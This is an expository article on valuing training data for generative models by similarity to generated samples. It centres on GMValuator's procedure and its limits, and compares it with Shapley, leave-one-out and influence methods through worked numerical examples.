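# Valuing training data by its similarity to what a generative model produces

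## Training data, generated samples and the question of value

Similarity-based data valuation estimates how much each item in a training set is worth to a generative model. It measures how closely the item resembles each image, sound or text in a batch of the model's outputs, then adds up the similarity scores. This takes much less computation than retraining the model and requires only the training set and the outputs. Whether the total is a good measure of the item's value depends on what one wants to know about the item.

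A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as images, songs or documents, and produces new ones of the same kind. Each example it learns from is a training item, and each output is a generated sample.

Many image generators, Stable Diffusion among them, are diffusion models. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, set out the standard recipe. During training, the computer takes a picture $x_0$, picks a step $t$ (commonly between 1 and 1,000) and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

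$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the picture remains at late steps. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time, until a clean picture is left. The training pictures affect this output only through the parameters, so nobody can simply look up its sources.

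To compare a training item with a generated sample, one needs a measure of distance. Comparing pixels works badly: shift a photograph slightly to the left and most pixel values change, although a viewer sees the same photograph. Most methods therefore compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an item, so that items the network treats as alike lie close together. CLIP, a network that places images and captions in one common space, is a frequent choice. Closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ may mean a small Euclidean (straight-line) distance or a high cosine similarity,

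$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the Euclidean distance is about 1.41.

The task is to assign a number to each of $n$ training items, given $m$ generated samples. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2023) posed the problem this way for image generators in *GMValuator* and computed the numbers from distances. Each pair of a training item and a generated sample has an attribution score, so there are $n \times m$ scores. The data value of an item is the sum of its attribution scores over all $m$ samples.

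### Resemblance, copying and contribution

Suppose a photographer has 50 pictures of lighthouses in a training set of 100,000. Someone uses the finished model to make 1,000 images, and each of her pictures receives a data value. A reader of those values may want to know whether her pictures resemble the outputs, which can be checked by comparing them. The reader may instead want to know whether the model memorised her pictures, meaning that it stored them closely enough to reproduce them, wholly or in part. A third question is whether the outputs would be different without her pictures. This is a question about contribution, and it involves a comparison with a model trained without them.

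A photographer's 50 lighthouse pictures may resemble hundreds of a model's outputs without having much effect on them. If the training set holds 3,000 other lighthouses in similar light, a model trained without hers would produce much the same images. A lighthouse photograph from outside the training set could be just as similar to the outputs. Conversely, if hers are the only foggy pictures in the set, the model may have learned fog from them and put it into street scenes that look nothing like a lighthouse. If an output repeats one of her pictures down to the gulls, that is strong evidence that the picture influenced the model, but it is no evidence about the other 49.

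Recent work on language models makes similar distinctions. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) separates similarity to existing text, causal influence on the model, and whether developers used the text at all. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that lists the training documents most similar to an output, based on the model's own representations, but explicitly makes no claim that those documents influenced the output. *LoRIF* (2026) supports this caution with tests on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, comparing retrieval by similarity with methods that use the model's gradients. Retrieval by similarity often found texts that looked relevant, but training the model on them for one further step did not necessarily make the target answer more probable.

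There is also some evidence that a training text can contribute to an output whose wording it does not resemble. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 language model and selected a Wikipedia article about a band from its training set. They had GPT-4 write texts progressively less similar to the article, ending with stories on a similar topic in entirely different words. For those stories, the article ranked about 142nd to 146th in estimated contribution among some 320,000 training texts, but about 20,917th by BM25, a standard measure of shared vocabulary. They estimated contribution from gradients recorded during training, not by retraining the model without the article. BM25 only counts words, so the result does not show how an embedding, which can register a shared topic, would have ranked the article.

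For images, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, define a set of training images as influential for an output if a model retrained from scratch without them can no longer reproduce that output. They distinguish this kind of contribution from replication, because image models mostly produce pictures distinct from any single training picture. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, warn that attribution scores, even those designed to estimate contribution, do not alone establish copying or a right to payment.

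### Leave-one-out and Data Shapley

Researchers had formal definitions of contribution before they turned to generative models. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, worked on supervised learning, where a model predicts a known answer, such as a diagnosis from a patient's history. Write $D$ for the training set and $V(S)$ for the performance of a model that has learned from the subset $S$. The simplest value of item $i$ is the performance lost by leaving it out:

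$$\phi_i = V(D) - V(D\setminus\{i\})$$

This leave-one-out value is misleading when one item can replace another. Suppose the training set holds only two pictures, the photographer's lighthouse and a colleague's near-duplicate. A model trained on either picture or both scores 1, and a model trained on neither scores 0. Removing one picture leaves the score at 1, so each has a leave-one-out value of 0, even though removing both would reduce the score to 0.

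Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou adapted from a 1953 rule in game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, looks at every subset the item might join:

$$\phi_i = C\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the gain from adding item $i$ to $S$. The denominator is the number of subsets of the same size as $S$, so the formula averages the gain within each size and gives all sizes equal weight. The constant $C$ sets the scale and is usually $1/n$. In the two-picture case, the photographer's lighthouse picture adds 1 to an empty set and 0 to a set that already has the colleague's, so its value is the average, ½. The colleague's picture also gets ½.

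Ghorbani and Zou justify the formula by fairness. An item that never changes performance should get zero. Two items that always add the same amount should get the same value. If performance is a sum of separate scores, an item's value should be the sum of its values for each score. They present these three conditions as enough to fix the formula up to the constant $C$, but leave-one-out also meets all three. Adding a fourth condition, that the values add up to the total gain from training, singles out the Shapley value. Wang and colleagues include this condition in their statement of Data Shapley. In the example, the Shapley values of one half add up to the total gain of 1, while the leave-one-out values add up to 0.

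In the supervised setting, the values did reflect how useful the data was. Ghorbani and Zou used the records of 1,000 UK Biobank patients for each of two cancer-prediction tasks, removing patients in order of value and retraining the model as they went. Accuracy fell when they removed the highest-valued patients first and rose when they removed low-valued ones. They also stress that an item's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the data.

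An "item" in these formulas can also be a whole contributor. Lin and colleagues treat each artist or other source as one player, so all 50 lighthouse pictures enter or leave together. The photographer's pictures may be so similar that removing any one makes no difference, even though removing all 50 does. Adding up 50 separate values can therefore misstate her contribution.

### Why the formulas are hard to apply to generators

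Both formulas need a performance measure $V$. A classifier has an obvious one, the share of correct answers on examples held back from training, but a generated lighthouse is not correct or incorrect. Researchers use several substitutes:

- The inception score runs generated images through a classifier. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images spread over many classes.
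- The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better.
- Log-likelihood measures how probable real data are under the distribution that the generator has learned.

The choice of measure also depends on what the model is for. Lin and colleagues used a different measure for each of their three image models: the inception score for small pictures of objects, the spread over demographic clusters for celebrity faces, and the 90th percentile of a computed aesthetic score for Post-Impressionist paintings. The photographer's lighthouse pictures could well raise an aesthetic score and lower a diversity score, in which case they would have two different values, both valid.

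The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Exact Shapley values require training a model on every subset of the training set. The photographer's 50 pictures alone have $2^{50}$ subsets, about a million billion. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the work by adding items in random orders and averaging the gains, but measuring each gain still requires training. Even leave-one-out needs one extra model per item, or 100,000 models here. Lin and colleagues estimate that training a single diffusion model can take up to hundreds of GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day), and that generating 50,000 images to measure quality takes about five more.

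Some methods avoid this retraining, but each has drawbacks. Lin and colleagues remove many of a trained model's parameters and briefly fine-tune the rest on each subset. This cut the time per subset to between 10 and 23 minutes, for at most 258 contributors. The method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* adds up each item's estimated effect during ordinary training, and in its simplest form needs little extra computation. But whoever trains the model must choose the examples that define good performance before training starts, so the method cannot be applied to a batch of outputs that the photographer asks about later. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues defined leave-one-out for diffusion models directly in terms of generation, as the change in the model's denoising behaviour around a given output. They too call the direct calculation infeasible, so they estimate the result.

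### Two early methods for particular models

*Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) addresses the question for generative adversarial networks (GANs) with a method that Yang and colleagues call IF4GAN. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those samples from real items. Only the discriminator receives the training items. Leaving one out changes a discriminator update, which changes the signal to the generator at the next step and so affects later updates to both. IF4GAN uses a linear approximation at every step to estimate the resulting change in the generator's parameters, then converts that estimate into an expected change in a quality measure such as FID. An item is "harmful" if the measure would improve without it.

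Training images can be harmful in this sense without being defective. When a GAN for handwritten digits drew too many 1s, the method marked many images of the digit 1 for removal. Which images count as harmful also depends on the measure, though less in the experiments than one might expect. Out of 50,000 digits, Terashita and colleagues removed the 25,000 that looked most harmful to the inception score. On average, that score rose by 0.14 and FID fell by 0.36. When they chose the 25,000 by FID instead, the inception score rose by 0.10 and FID fell by 0.38. Yang and colleagues describe such results as inconsistent across measures, but here both selections improved both measures, perhaps because both measures relied on the same digit classifier. Terashita and colleagues still caution that an item harmful under one measure may not be harmful under another, since removal seemed to make the digits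 more varied but no sharper. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) continues this work on estimating how training data influences measures of GAN quality.

Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, asked about single samples instead of overall quality: which training items do most to make a given sample likely under the model? A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each item into a short code and learns to rebuild the item from it. Their method, VAE-TracIn, uses copies of the model saved at $C$ points during training, with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_C$. For a training item $x$ and a sample $z$ it computes

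$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_c)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_c),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\nabla\ell$ its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the loss grows fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that improves the model's fit to $x$ also improves its fit to $z$. Yang and colleagues count the cost of estimating second derivatives against this method, but Kong and Chaudhuri chose gradient products precisely to avoid them.

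To check their method, Kong and Chaudhuri tested whether each training item was the strongest influence on itself. It was in at least 99% of cases for handwritten digits, but in only about 60% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the VAE probably fitted the data poorly. The digit results make it harder to treat resemblance as a measure of value. Over 80% of the items that most helped a test digit showed the same digit, but so did about 40% of those that most hurt it, and both groups lay closer to the test digit than the average training item did. A resemblance score doesn't distinguish help from harm, so it would credit both groups. On the colour photographs, the strongest helpers tended to be bright or high-contrast pictures with matching colours. Kong and Chaudhuri thought the method was still hard to apply to very large models. As one remedy, they proposed searching an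 embedding space for the training items most similar to the sample and computing influence only for those.

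## Computing the score step by step

GMValuator does not use the model's parameters, so the procedure is the same for a GAN, a VAE or a diffusion model:

1. Generate $m$ samples with the trained model.
2. Compute an embedding of every training item and every sample.
3. For each sample, find a shortlist of training items with nearby embeddings.
4. Measure the distance $d$ from the sample to each item on the shortlist with a slower, more careful comparison, and keep the $k$ closest.
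5. Rate the sample's quality $q$ on a scale from 0 to 1.
6. Divide $q$ among the $k$ closest items, with larger shares for closer ones, and give every other item zero.
7. Add up each item's scores over all $m$ samples.

Write $P_j$ for the top-k neighbours of generated sample $\hat x_j$, and $d_{ij}$ for its distance from training item $x_i$. The attribution score and the data value are then

$$\mathcal V(x_i,\hat x_j)=\begin{cases}q_j\,\dfrac{\exp(-d_{ij})}{\sum_{l\in P_j}\exp(-d_{lj})} & \text{if } x_i\in P_j\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \phi_i=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal V(x_i,\hat x_j).$$

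Yang and colleagues designed the procedure around three difficulties. Comparing every training item with every sample takes too long. A garbled output should give less credit to nearby training items than a good output does. And a sum over the whole training set would give even irrelevant items a little credit, since no distance is infinite, and this credit adds up when the set is large. They chose $\exp(-d)$ to turn a distance into something like a likelihood, and they offer a theorem to support using distance.

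### Samples and embeddings

The values depend on which $m$ samples the model generates. The photographer's lighthouses will score higher if someone asks a text-to-image model for 1,000 harbour scenes than if they ask for 1,000 portraits, even though the model and the training set are the same. Anyone who reports a data value should therefore also report how they produced the samples.

Embedding makes the comparisons practical. With 100,000 training items and 1,000 samples, there are 100 million pairs to compare. A 512 × 512-pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, while an embedding may have 512, so each comparison becomes about 1,500 times smaller. Yang and colleagues use CLIP to compute the embeddings.

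People usually compare CLIP embeddings by cosine similarity, but the shortlisting method below estimates Euclidean distance. If every embedding is first scaled to length 1, the nearest item is also the one with the highest cosine, because $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(a,b)$. *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several such conversions. Faiss is a widely used open-source toolkit for searching large collections of embeddings.

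### Shortlisting by product quantization

To find a sample's neighbours quickly, GMValuator compresses the embeddings of the training items. The simplest way to do this is to group the embeddings into clusters and replace each embedding with its cluster's number. With 256 clusters, that number fits in one byte. But in a training set of 100,000 items, each cluster would hold about 390 items on average, and a search could not distinguish between items in the same cluster. Using more clusters would reduce the error but require more computation to form them and more storage for their centres.

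Product quantization gets around this by cutting each embedding into pieces and clustering the pieces separately, as *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) explains. *Reconfigurable Inverted Index* (2018) describes the usual version, which has 256 cluster centres for each piece and uses one byte to record the nearest. If an embedding of 512 numbers is cut into 64 pieces of 8, its code takes 64 bytes, while the original takes 2,048 at four bytes per number. For 50 million items, that is 3.2 gigabytes instead of 102. The 64 sets of centres contain only 16,384 centres in total, but these combine into $256^{64}$ different codes, so two items rarely share a code unless their embeddings are very close.

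To search, the program cuts the sample's embedding into the same pieces and computes the squared distance from each piece to each of its 256 centres, which gives a table of 64 × 256 numbers. To estimate the distance to a training item, the program reads the item's 64-byte code, looks up one number in the table for each byte, and adds the numbers. With $M$ pieces, each item takes $M$ look-ups and $M-1$ additions, according to *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026).

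All the error in the estimated distance comes from rounding the training item to its nearest centres, since the sample's embedding stays exact. For example, suppose a training item's embedding, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8), is split into two pairs whose nearest centres are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.9). If the sample's embedding is (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6), the squared distances from its two pairs to the corresponding centres are 0.10 each. The estimate is therefore 0.20, while the true squared distance is 0.18.

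Yang and colleagues give the time complexity of this search as $mQD$, where $Q$ is the number of clusters and $D$ is the length of an embedding. This accounts for computing the tables, but a plain search must also scan all $n$ codes for every sample. Its time therefore still grows with the size of the training set, though each item takes little time to check. Faiss can combine compressed codes with methods that skip most of the collection.

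Any such shortcut can miss true neighbours. Douze and colleagues measure this loss by recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the fast search returns. (In the GMValuator paper, "recall phase" instead means the shortlisting itself.) A user can check recall by running an exact search for a few hundred samples and comparing the lists. A training set as small as the photographer's can also be searched without compression. Comparing 1,000 samples with 100,000 embeddings of 512 numbers takes about 51 billion multiplications, which a single modern processor can do in seconds.

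### Re-ranking by perceptual distance

The shortlist comes from compressed embeddings, so its order is only approximate. GMValuator therefore compares the sample with each shortlisted item again, using a network built to measure how similar two images look. This perceptual distance is the $d$ in the formula, and the embeddings are used only to select the shortlist. Yang and colleagues propose two measures, LPIPS and DreamSim, and the choice between them affects the results and the running time. With a shortlist of 200 and 1,000 samples, the slow comparison runs 200,000 times instead of 100 million.

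The shortlist has to be longer than $k$ for re-ranking to change which items receive credit. If it had exactly $k$ items, re-ranking could change only their shares. The paper is unclear about the shortlist's length because it describes re-ranking the "top k" items from the shortlisting step. The experiments evidently used lists longer than $k$, with 200 items in one timing test and between 100 and 700 in another.

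Re-ranking also changed the lists. Yang and colleagues measured the share of a generated digit's neighbours that showed the same digit. With embeddings from AlexNet, an older network, re-ranking with DreamSim raised this share from 79.8% to 88.7%. With CLIP embeddings, it rose from 86.4% to 88.8%. Re-ranking can thus make up for a mediocre embedding, provided the right items are on the shortlist.

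### Rating the quality of each sample

Without a quality rating, the scores for every sample would add up to 1, however bad the sample. Yang and colleagues illustrated this by feeding a generator noise from a uniform distribution instead of the normal one. The resulting image was poor and its four nearest training images looked nothing like it, yet those four still received high scores. Multiplying the scores by the quality rating $q$ reduces the total for such a sample.

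The rating comes from MANIQA, a neural network that scores an image for sharpness, colour accuracy, composition and general appeal. IQA-PyTorch, a software library of image quality measures, lists MANIQA as a no-reference method, which needs no second image for comparison. The library offers three versions trained on different datasets, so anyone reporting data values should state which one they used. The formula assumes that $q$ is between 0 and 1, but the score ranges the library lists for some measures are typical, not guaranteed.

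Yang and colleagues tested the rating on handwritten digits. They put noisy images in the training set and low-quality outputs among the generated samples. Without the rating, the noisy training images ranked too high, presumably because they were the nearest neighbours of the bad outputs. They also report that the top neighbours' scores were generally higher without the rating, but that follows from the formula, since $q$ is never more than 1.

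A measure of general appeal may not suit every purpose. If a user asks for grainy, foggy lighthouses, MANIQA may rate the results low because they aren't sharp. The photographer's foggy pictures would then lose value even though the model did what the user wanted. For music or text, one would need a different rating or have to set $q$ to 1 throughout.

### A worked example

This example uses two generated samples, four training items and $k=3$. Sample A has quality 0.8, and its three nearest items are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Sample B has quality 0.4, and its nearest items are $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$.

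| Item | Distance to A | exp(−d) | Score for A | Distance to B | exp(−d) | Score for B | Data value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.20 | 0.819 | 0.308 | not in top 3 | – | 0 | 0.308 |
| $x_2$ | 0.35 | 0.705 | 0.265 | 0.30 | 0.741 | 0.146 | 0.411 |
| $x_3$ | 0.50 | 0.607 | 0.228 | 0.30 | 0.741 | 0.146 | 0.374 |
| $x_4$ | not in top 3 | – | 0 | 0.60 | 0.549 | 0.108 | 0.108 |

For sample A, the three values of $\exp(-d)$ add up to 2.130, so $x_1$ scores 0.8 × 0.819 / 2.130 = 0.308. The four data values add up to 1.2, which is the total quality of the two samples. The data values of a training set always add up to the sum of the $q_j$. Dividing every value by $m$ leaves the ranking unchanged and makes runs with different numbers of samples easier to compare.

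The closest match in the example is between $x_1$ and sample A, but $x_1$ ranks only third. Both $x_2$ and $x_3$ rank higher because each appears in two lists, even though $x_3$ is the most distant of A's three neighbours.

### Why the value is mostly a count of appearances

The function $\exp(-d)$ changes little over the distances in the example. It falls from 0.819 at a distance of 0.20 to 0.607 at 0.50, so the closest of A's neighbours gets only 1.35 times as much as the most distant. Giving all three equal shares would have produced similar results. The table below compares equal shares with GMValuator's rule and two steeper ones.

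| Rule for dividing q | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.133 |
| exp(−d), as in GMValuator | 0.308 | 0.411 | 0.374 | 0.108 |
| 1/d | 0.406 | 0.392 | 0.322 | 0.080 |
| exp(−10d) | 0.628 | 0.335 | 0.226 | 0.010 |

With distances like these, an item's data value is mostly a count of how often it appears among the top-$k$ neighbours, weighted by the quality of the samples. The cut-off at $k$ affects the value far more than the distances within the list do. Without the cut-off, if all distances lay between 0 and 1, an exact copy of the sample would score less than three times as high as the least similar item in the training set.

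Yang and colleagues first describe the score as inversely proportional to distance, as in the 1/d row, but then adopt $\exp(-d)$. In this example, the two rules give different items the highest value.

In the last row, all the distances are ten times larger. The formula has no parameter to adjust for the scale of the distance measure, so changing the measure also changes how steeply the shares fall. Distances between raw pixel values can be much larger than perceptual ones, and with them the nearest item might take nearly all of $q$. A steeper fall brings the value closer to a search for near-copies, which is not necessarily better. The formula gives no reason to prefer one scale to another.

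By contrast, adding the same amount to all of a sample's distances does not change the scores. If A's neighbours were at 0.70, 0.85 and 1.00, every score would be the same, because the extra factor $\exp(-0.5)$ cancels. The scores for a sample therefore add up to its full $q$ even when nothing in the training set is close to it. The quality rating does not prevent this, because MANIQA does not use the training items. A sharp, well-composed picture unlike anything in the training set gives its $k$ nearest items as much total credit as a near-copy of the same quality would.

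One way to avoid this would be to credit only items within a fixed distance of the sample. Douze and colleagues use the term "range search" for finding such items. Nobody would then get credit for some samples, but the user would have to choose the distance.

#### Competition between similar items

Because each sample has only $k$ places and a fixed $q$, similar training items divide a limited amount of credit. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs show lighthouses, their average quality is 0.6 and $k$ is 30. These outputs have 6,000 places, worth roughly 0.02 each. If the photographer's 50 pictures share them evenly with 3,000 other lighthouse pictures, hers fill about 98 places and score about 2 in total. If hers were the only lighthouse pictures in the training set, they would fill all 6,000 places and score 120.

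A plain sum of similarities would give her the same total in both cases. GMValuator lowers the value of items that have many substitutes, as the Shapley value does, but it counts neighbours rather than measuring what the model would have produced without those items. Exact copies lower each other's value in the same way, and Yang and colleagues assume a training set without duplicates.

#### Items that appear too often

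Counting appearances is known to work less well when embeddings have many dimensions, because some items, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others, including some they have little to do with, while many items never appear. To measure this, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, listed the five nearest neighbours of every image for four image encoders on four datasets. The most frequent 1% of images appeared between 4 and 17 times as often as the average image, and between 10% and 31% of images appeared in no list. Without hubs, they would expect the most frequent 1% to appear a little over twice as often as the average image, and less than 1% of images to appear in no list.

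These figures come from comparing real images with each other, and CLIP was not among the encoders, so they may not carry over exactly to GMValuator's lists. Re-ranking with a different measure may also change which items act as hubs. But the cause Salvy and colleagues describe is general. An item's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction where the data are denser, so items in dense regions appear in more lists. An unremarkable lighthouse picture could gain value because it is close to the average of the collection.

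The best correction in the comparison rescales the distances item by item until every item is about equally far from its own neighbours. On average, this reduced how often the most frequent 1% of items appeared as neighbours from 8.8 times the average to 1.7 times. One could apply the same correction to the training set before looking up neighbours for generated samples, but its effect on data values would need a separate test.

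### Choosing k and m

Since the cut-off does most of the work, the choice of $k$ can reorder the results. In the four-item example, $x_1$ ranks first with $k=1$, second with $k=2$ and third with $k=3$:

| Item | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.800 | 0.430 | 0.308 |
| $x_2$ | 0.400 or 0 | 0.570 | 0.411 |
| $x_3$ | 0 or 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.374 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.108 |

(With $k=1$, the tie between $x_2$ and $x_3$ for sample B has to be broken arbitrarily.)

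A small $k$ makes the value depend on close matches and leaves most of the training set at zero. A large $k$ gives items that may have little in common with the sample almost as much credit as the closest ones. Yang and colleagues ran their class tests with $k$ at 30, 50 and 100. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 77% of the neighbours came from the sample's own class with $k=30$, but only 59% with $k=100$. For handwritten digits, the share fell only from 88.8% to 86.8%, probably because each digit has thousands of training images.

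There is no standard value of $k$. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, used $k=50$ and LPIPS when they compared GMValuator with their own method of crediting contributors. Yang and colleagues used values between 5 and 15 for their tests on faces. Anyone who relies on a ranking should compute it for several values of $k$ and check whether the items of interest keep their places.

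The number of samples, $m$, limits how many items can have a value above zero. With 1,000 samples and $k=30$, there are 30,000 neighbour places, so at least 70,000 of the 100,000 training items must score zero. Yang and colleagues tested $m$ at 1, 10, 30 and 50 on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using GANs and diffusion models. For each setting, they generated samples of one class, looked up the neighbours without re-ranking and recorded how many belonged to that class, repeating the test ten times. As $m$ grew, the average hardly changed and the results varied less between repetitions.

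This shows that a few samples are enough to tell whether the neighbours are generally of the right kind. The test did not measure whether 50 samples are enough to value individual items, and a rough calculation suggests that they are far from enough. If a lighthouse picture is among the top 30 for 3 in every 1,000 outputs, it will appear about 3 times in a batch of 1,000 independent samples, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and in about one batch out of twenty it will not appear at all. With 100,000 samples it will appear about 300 times, with a standard deviation of 17, or 6% of the count.

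A contributor's total stabilizes with fewer samples than the value of a single picture. The photographer's 50 pictures together would appear about 150 times in 1,000 samples. If the appearances were independent, the standard deviation would be about 12, or 8% of the total. It will be larger in practice, because similar pictures tend to appear in the same lists. The simplest check is to generate a second batch, compute the values again and compare the two sets.

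### Running costs

Yang and colleagues timed GMValuator against the two earlier model-specific methods, VAE-TracIn and IF4GAN. In the comparison with VAE-TracIn, they measured the time to find the main contributors to one generated sample. In the comparison with IF4GAN, they measured the time to value a whole training set of digits that included 100 noisy images, using 10,000 generated samples. All times are in seconds.

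| Method | Digits, one sample | CIFAR-10, one sample | Noisy digits, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-TracIn | 47.9 | 66.2 | – |
| IF4GAN | – | – | 14,543 |
| GMValuator, no re-ranking | 0.25 | 0.76 | 2,137 |
| GMValuator, pixel distance | 0.34 | 1.23 | 3,388 |
| GMValuator, LPIPS | 0.48 | 2.41 | 4,771 |
| GMValuator, DreamSim | 1.71 | 15.49 | 17,086 |

Every version of GMValuator is faster than VAE-TracIn, by a factor of 28 to 190 on digits and about four with DreamSim on CIFAR-10. The DreamSim version is slower than IF4GAN, taking about 4 hours 45 minutes compared with just over 4 hours. That comparison depends on the number of samples, $m$, because GMValuator's running time is proportional to it. With 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, the DreamSim version would take less than half an hour. With the 100,000 samples used in the calculation above, even the LPIPS version would take about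 13 hours on the same consumer graphics card.

In a separate test on digits, shortlisting by product quantization took 0.25 seconds per sample, while an exhaustive search took 13.75 seconds. Yang and colleagues found similar results from both for shortlists of 100 to 700 items. The difference in speed may be due more to the software than to the method. The digit dataset has 60,000 training images, and comparing one embedding of 512 numbers with all of them takes about 31 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a small fraction of a second. An optimised exhaustive search would probably be much faster than 13.75 seconds.

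The case for compression is stronger for large collections. Yang and colleagues timed the shortlisting step on datasets from 100,000 to 50 million items and found that it slowed only marginally as the datasets grew. With the shortlist fixed at 200 items, re-ranking took most of the time, so the total time barely depended on the size of the training set. For a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the *Naruto* cartoon, each sample took 1.3 seconds with pixel distance, 3.1 with LPIPS and 6.3 with DreamSim. The preparation work does grow in proportion to the training set, because someone has to compute an embedding once for every training item, which requires access to all of them.

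## Choosing a similarity measure and checking it without retraining

GMValuator accepts any distance measure, and the choice affects which training items get credit. Suppose the photographer has a picture of a white lighthouse under a violet sky, and a model produces a violet harbour scene, a daylight view of the same lighthouse and a watercolour with the same composition. Each output resembles her picture in a different way. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statue of a cow. Other pictures match its colour, its pose or the ground beneath it, but none is clearly the most similar overall. Pixel distance, LPIPS and DreamSim each reduce such comparisons to a single number.

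### What each measure responds to

Pixel distance adds up the squared differences between corresponding pixels. It mostly reflects the position and colour of light and dark areas, so two unrelated pictures can be close if both show a pale sky above a dark sea.

LPIPS passes two images through a vision network and compares the network's internal responses at several layers. Its developers fitted it to the judgements of people who saw a reference image and two altered versions and said which was closer to the reference. *LipSim* (2023) describes two collections of such judgements, one published with LPIPS and one with DreamSim. The LPIPS collection concentrates on low-level distortions such as blur, and *VIEScore* (2023) notes that LPIPS is sensitive to distortions.

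DreamSim's developers used synthetic images that differ in layout, pose and content. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), they combined embeddings from several networks, tuned them on about 20,000 human-judged triplets, and defined the distance as one minus the cosine similarity. This distance cannot exceed 2, so $\exp(-d)$ differs between two items by at most a factor of 7.4, which is one reason GMValuator's shares are so even.

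CLIP was trained to match images with captions, so its embeddings mainly reflect what a caption would mention. *VIEScore* reports that CLIP cannot separate different subjects with very similar descriptions and is less sensitive to shape. Two white lighthouses on cliffs at sunset may therefore have almost the same CLIP embedding. DINO was trained without captions, to give altered versions of one photograph similar embeddings. *VIEScore* attributes DINO's sensitivity to differences between subjects of the same class to this training, so DINO is better for telling one lighthouse from another.

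SSCD is a copy detector, built to recognise a picture after someone has cropped or edited it. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used it to remove near-copies from about a million pictures. They then trained CSD, a descriptor for artistic style, on the 511,921 that remained.

CSD starts from CLIP and learns from 3,840 tags, such as the names of artists and movements, from the pictures' captions. Training brings pictures with a shared tag closer together. Like DINO's training, it also brings together altered versions of the same picture. Somepalli and colleagues kept flips, rotations and resizing but left out blurring and colour changes, because these train a network to ignore style.

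One test of the CSD descriptor used paintings by 1,119 artists and measured how often a painting's nearest neighbour was by the same artist. CSD succeeded for 64.6% of paintings and a CLIP network of the same size for 59.4%. Among smaller networks, the figures were 56.2% for CSD, 52.2% for CLIP, 44.0% for DINO and 36.0% for SSCD. Both CSD and CLIP did much worse on generated pictures. When the prompt asked for a dog in the style of a named artist, CLIP tended to retrieve other dogs. CSD retrieved the named artist first for only 4.9% of generated pictures, and CLIP for 2.3%. Some of these failures may be due to the generator, which imitates some artists badly.

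### How the neighbours change with the measure

In *MaskBit*, Weber, Yu and colleagues (2024) retrieved the ten ImageNet training images nearest to each of several generated images, once by LPIPS and once by Hamming distance. Their generator encodes a picture as 256 tokens. With 12 bits per token, a picture becomes 3,072 bits, and the Hamming distance between two pictures is the number of bits that differ.

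The two lists differed. For a parrot and a space rocket, the LPIPS neighbours were closer in colour to the generated image than the Hamming neighbours were. Another experiment by Weber and colleagues suggests why. They flipped the same bit in all 256 tokens, a twelfth of the bits, and decoded the result. The texture, exposure or colours changed but the subject stayed the same, so two pictures can be close in Hamming distance and have quite different colours. They show only a few examples and do not count how many neighbours the lists share, so it is hard to tell how much a whole set of data values would change.

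One solution is to let the user name the aspect. Wang and colleagues trained a measure called TPIPS on about a million human judgements, each comparing three images on one aspect, such as lighting or pose. A picture's neighbours therefore depend on the text prompt. One version embeds each image separately, so a user can store the embeddings and search a large collection. Another is more accurate but has to process each pair of images together. The first would suit GMValuator's shortlisting stage and the second its re-ranking stage. The photographer could then receive one value for composition and another for light.

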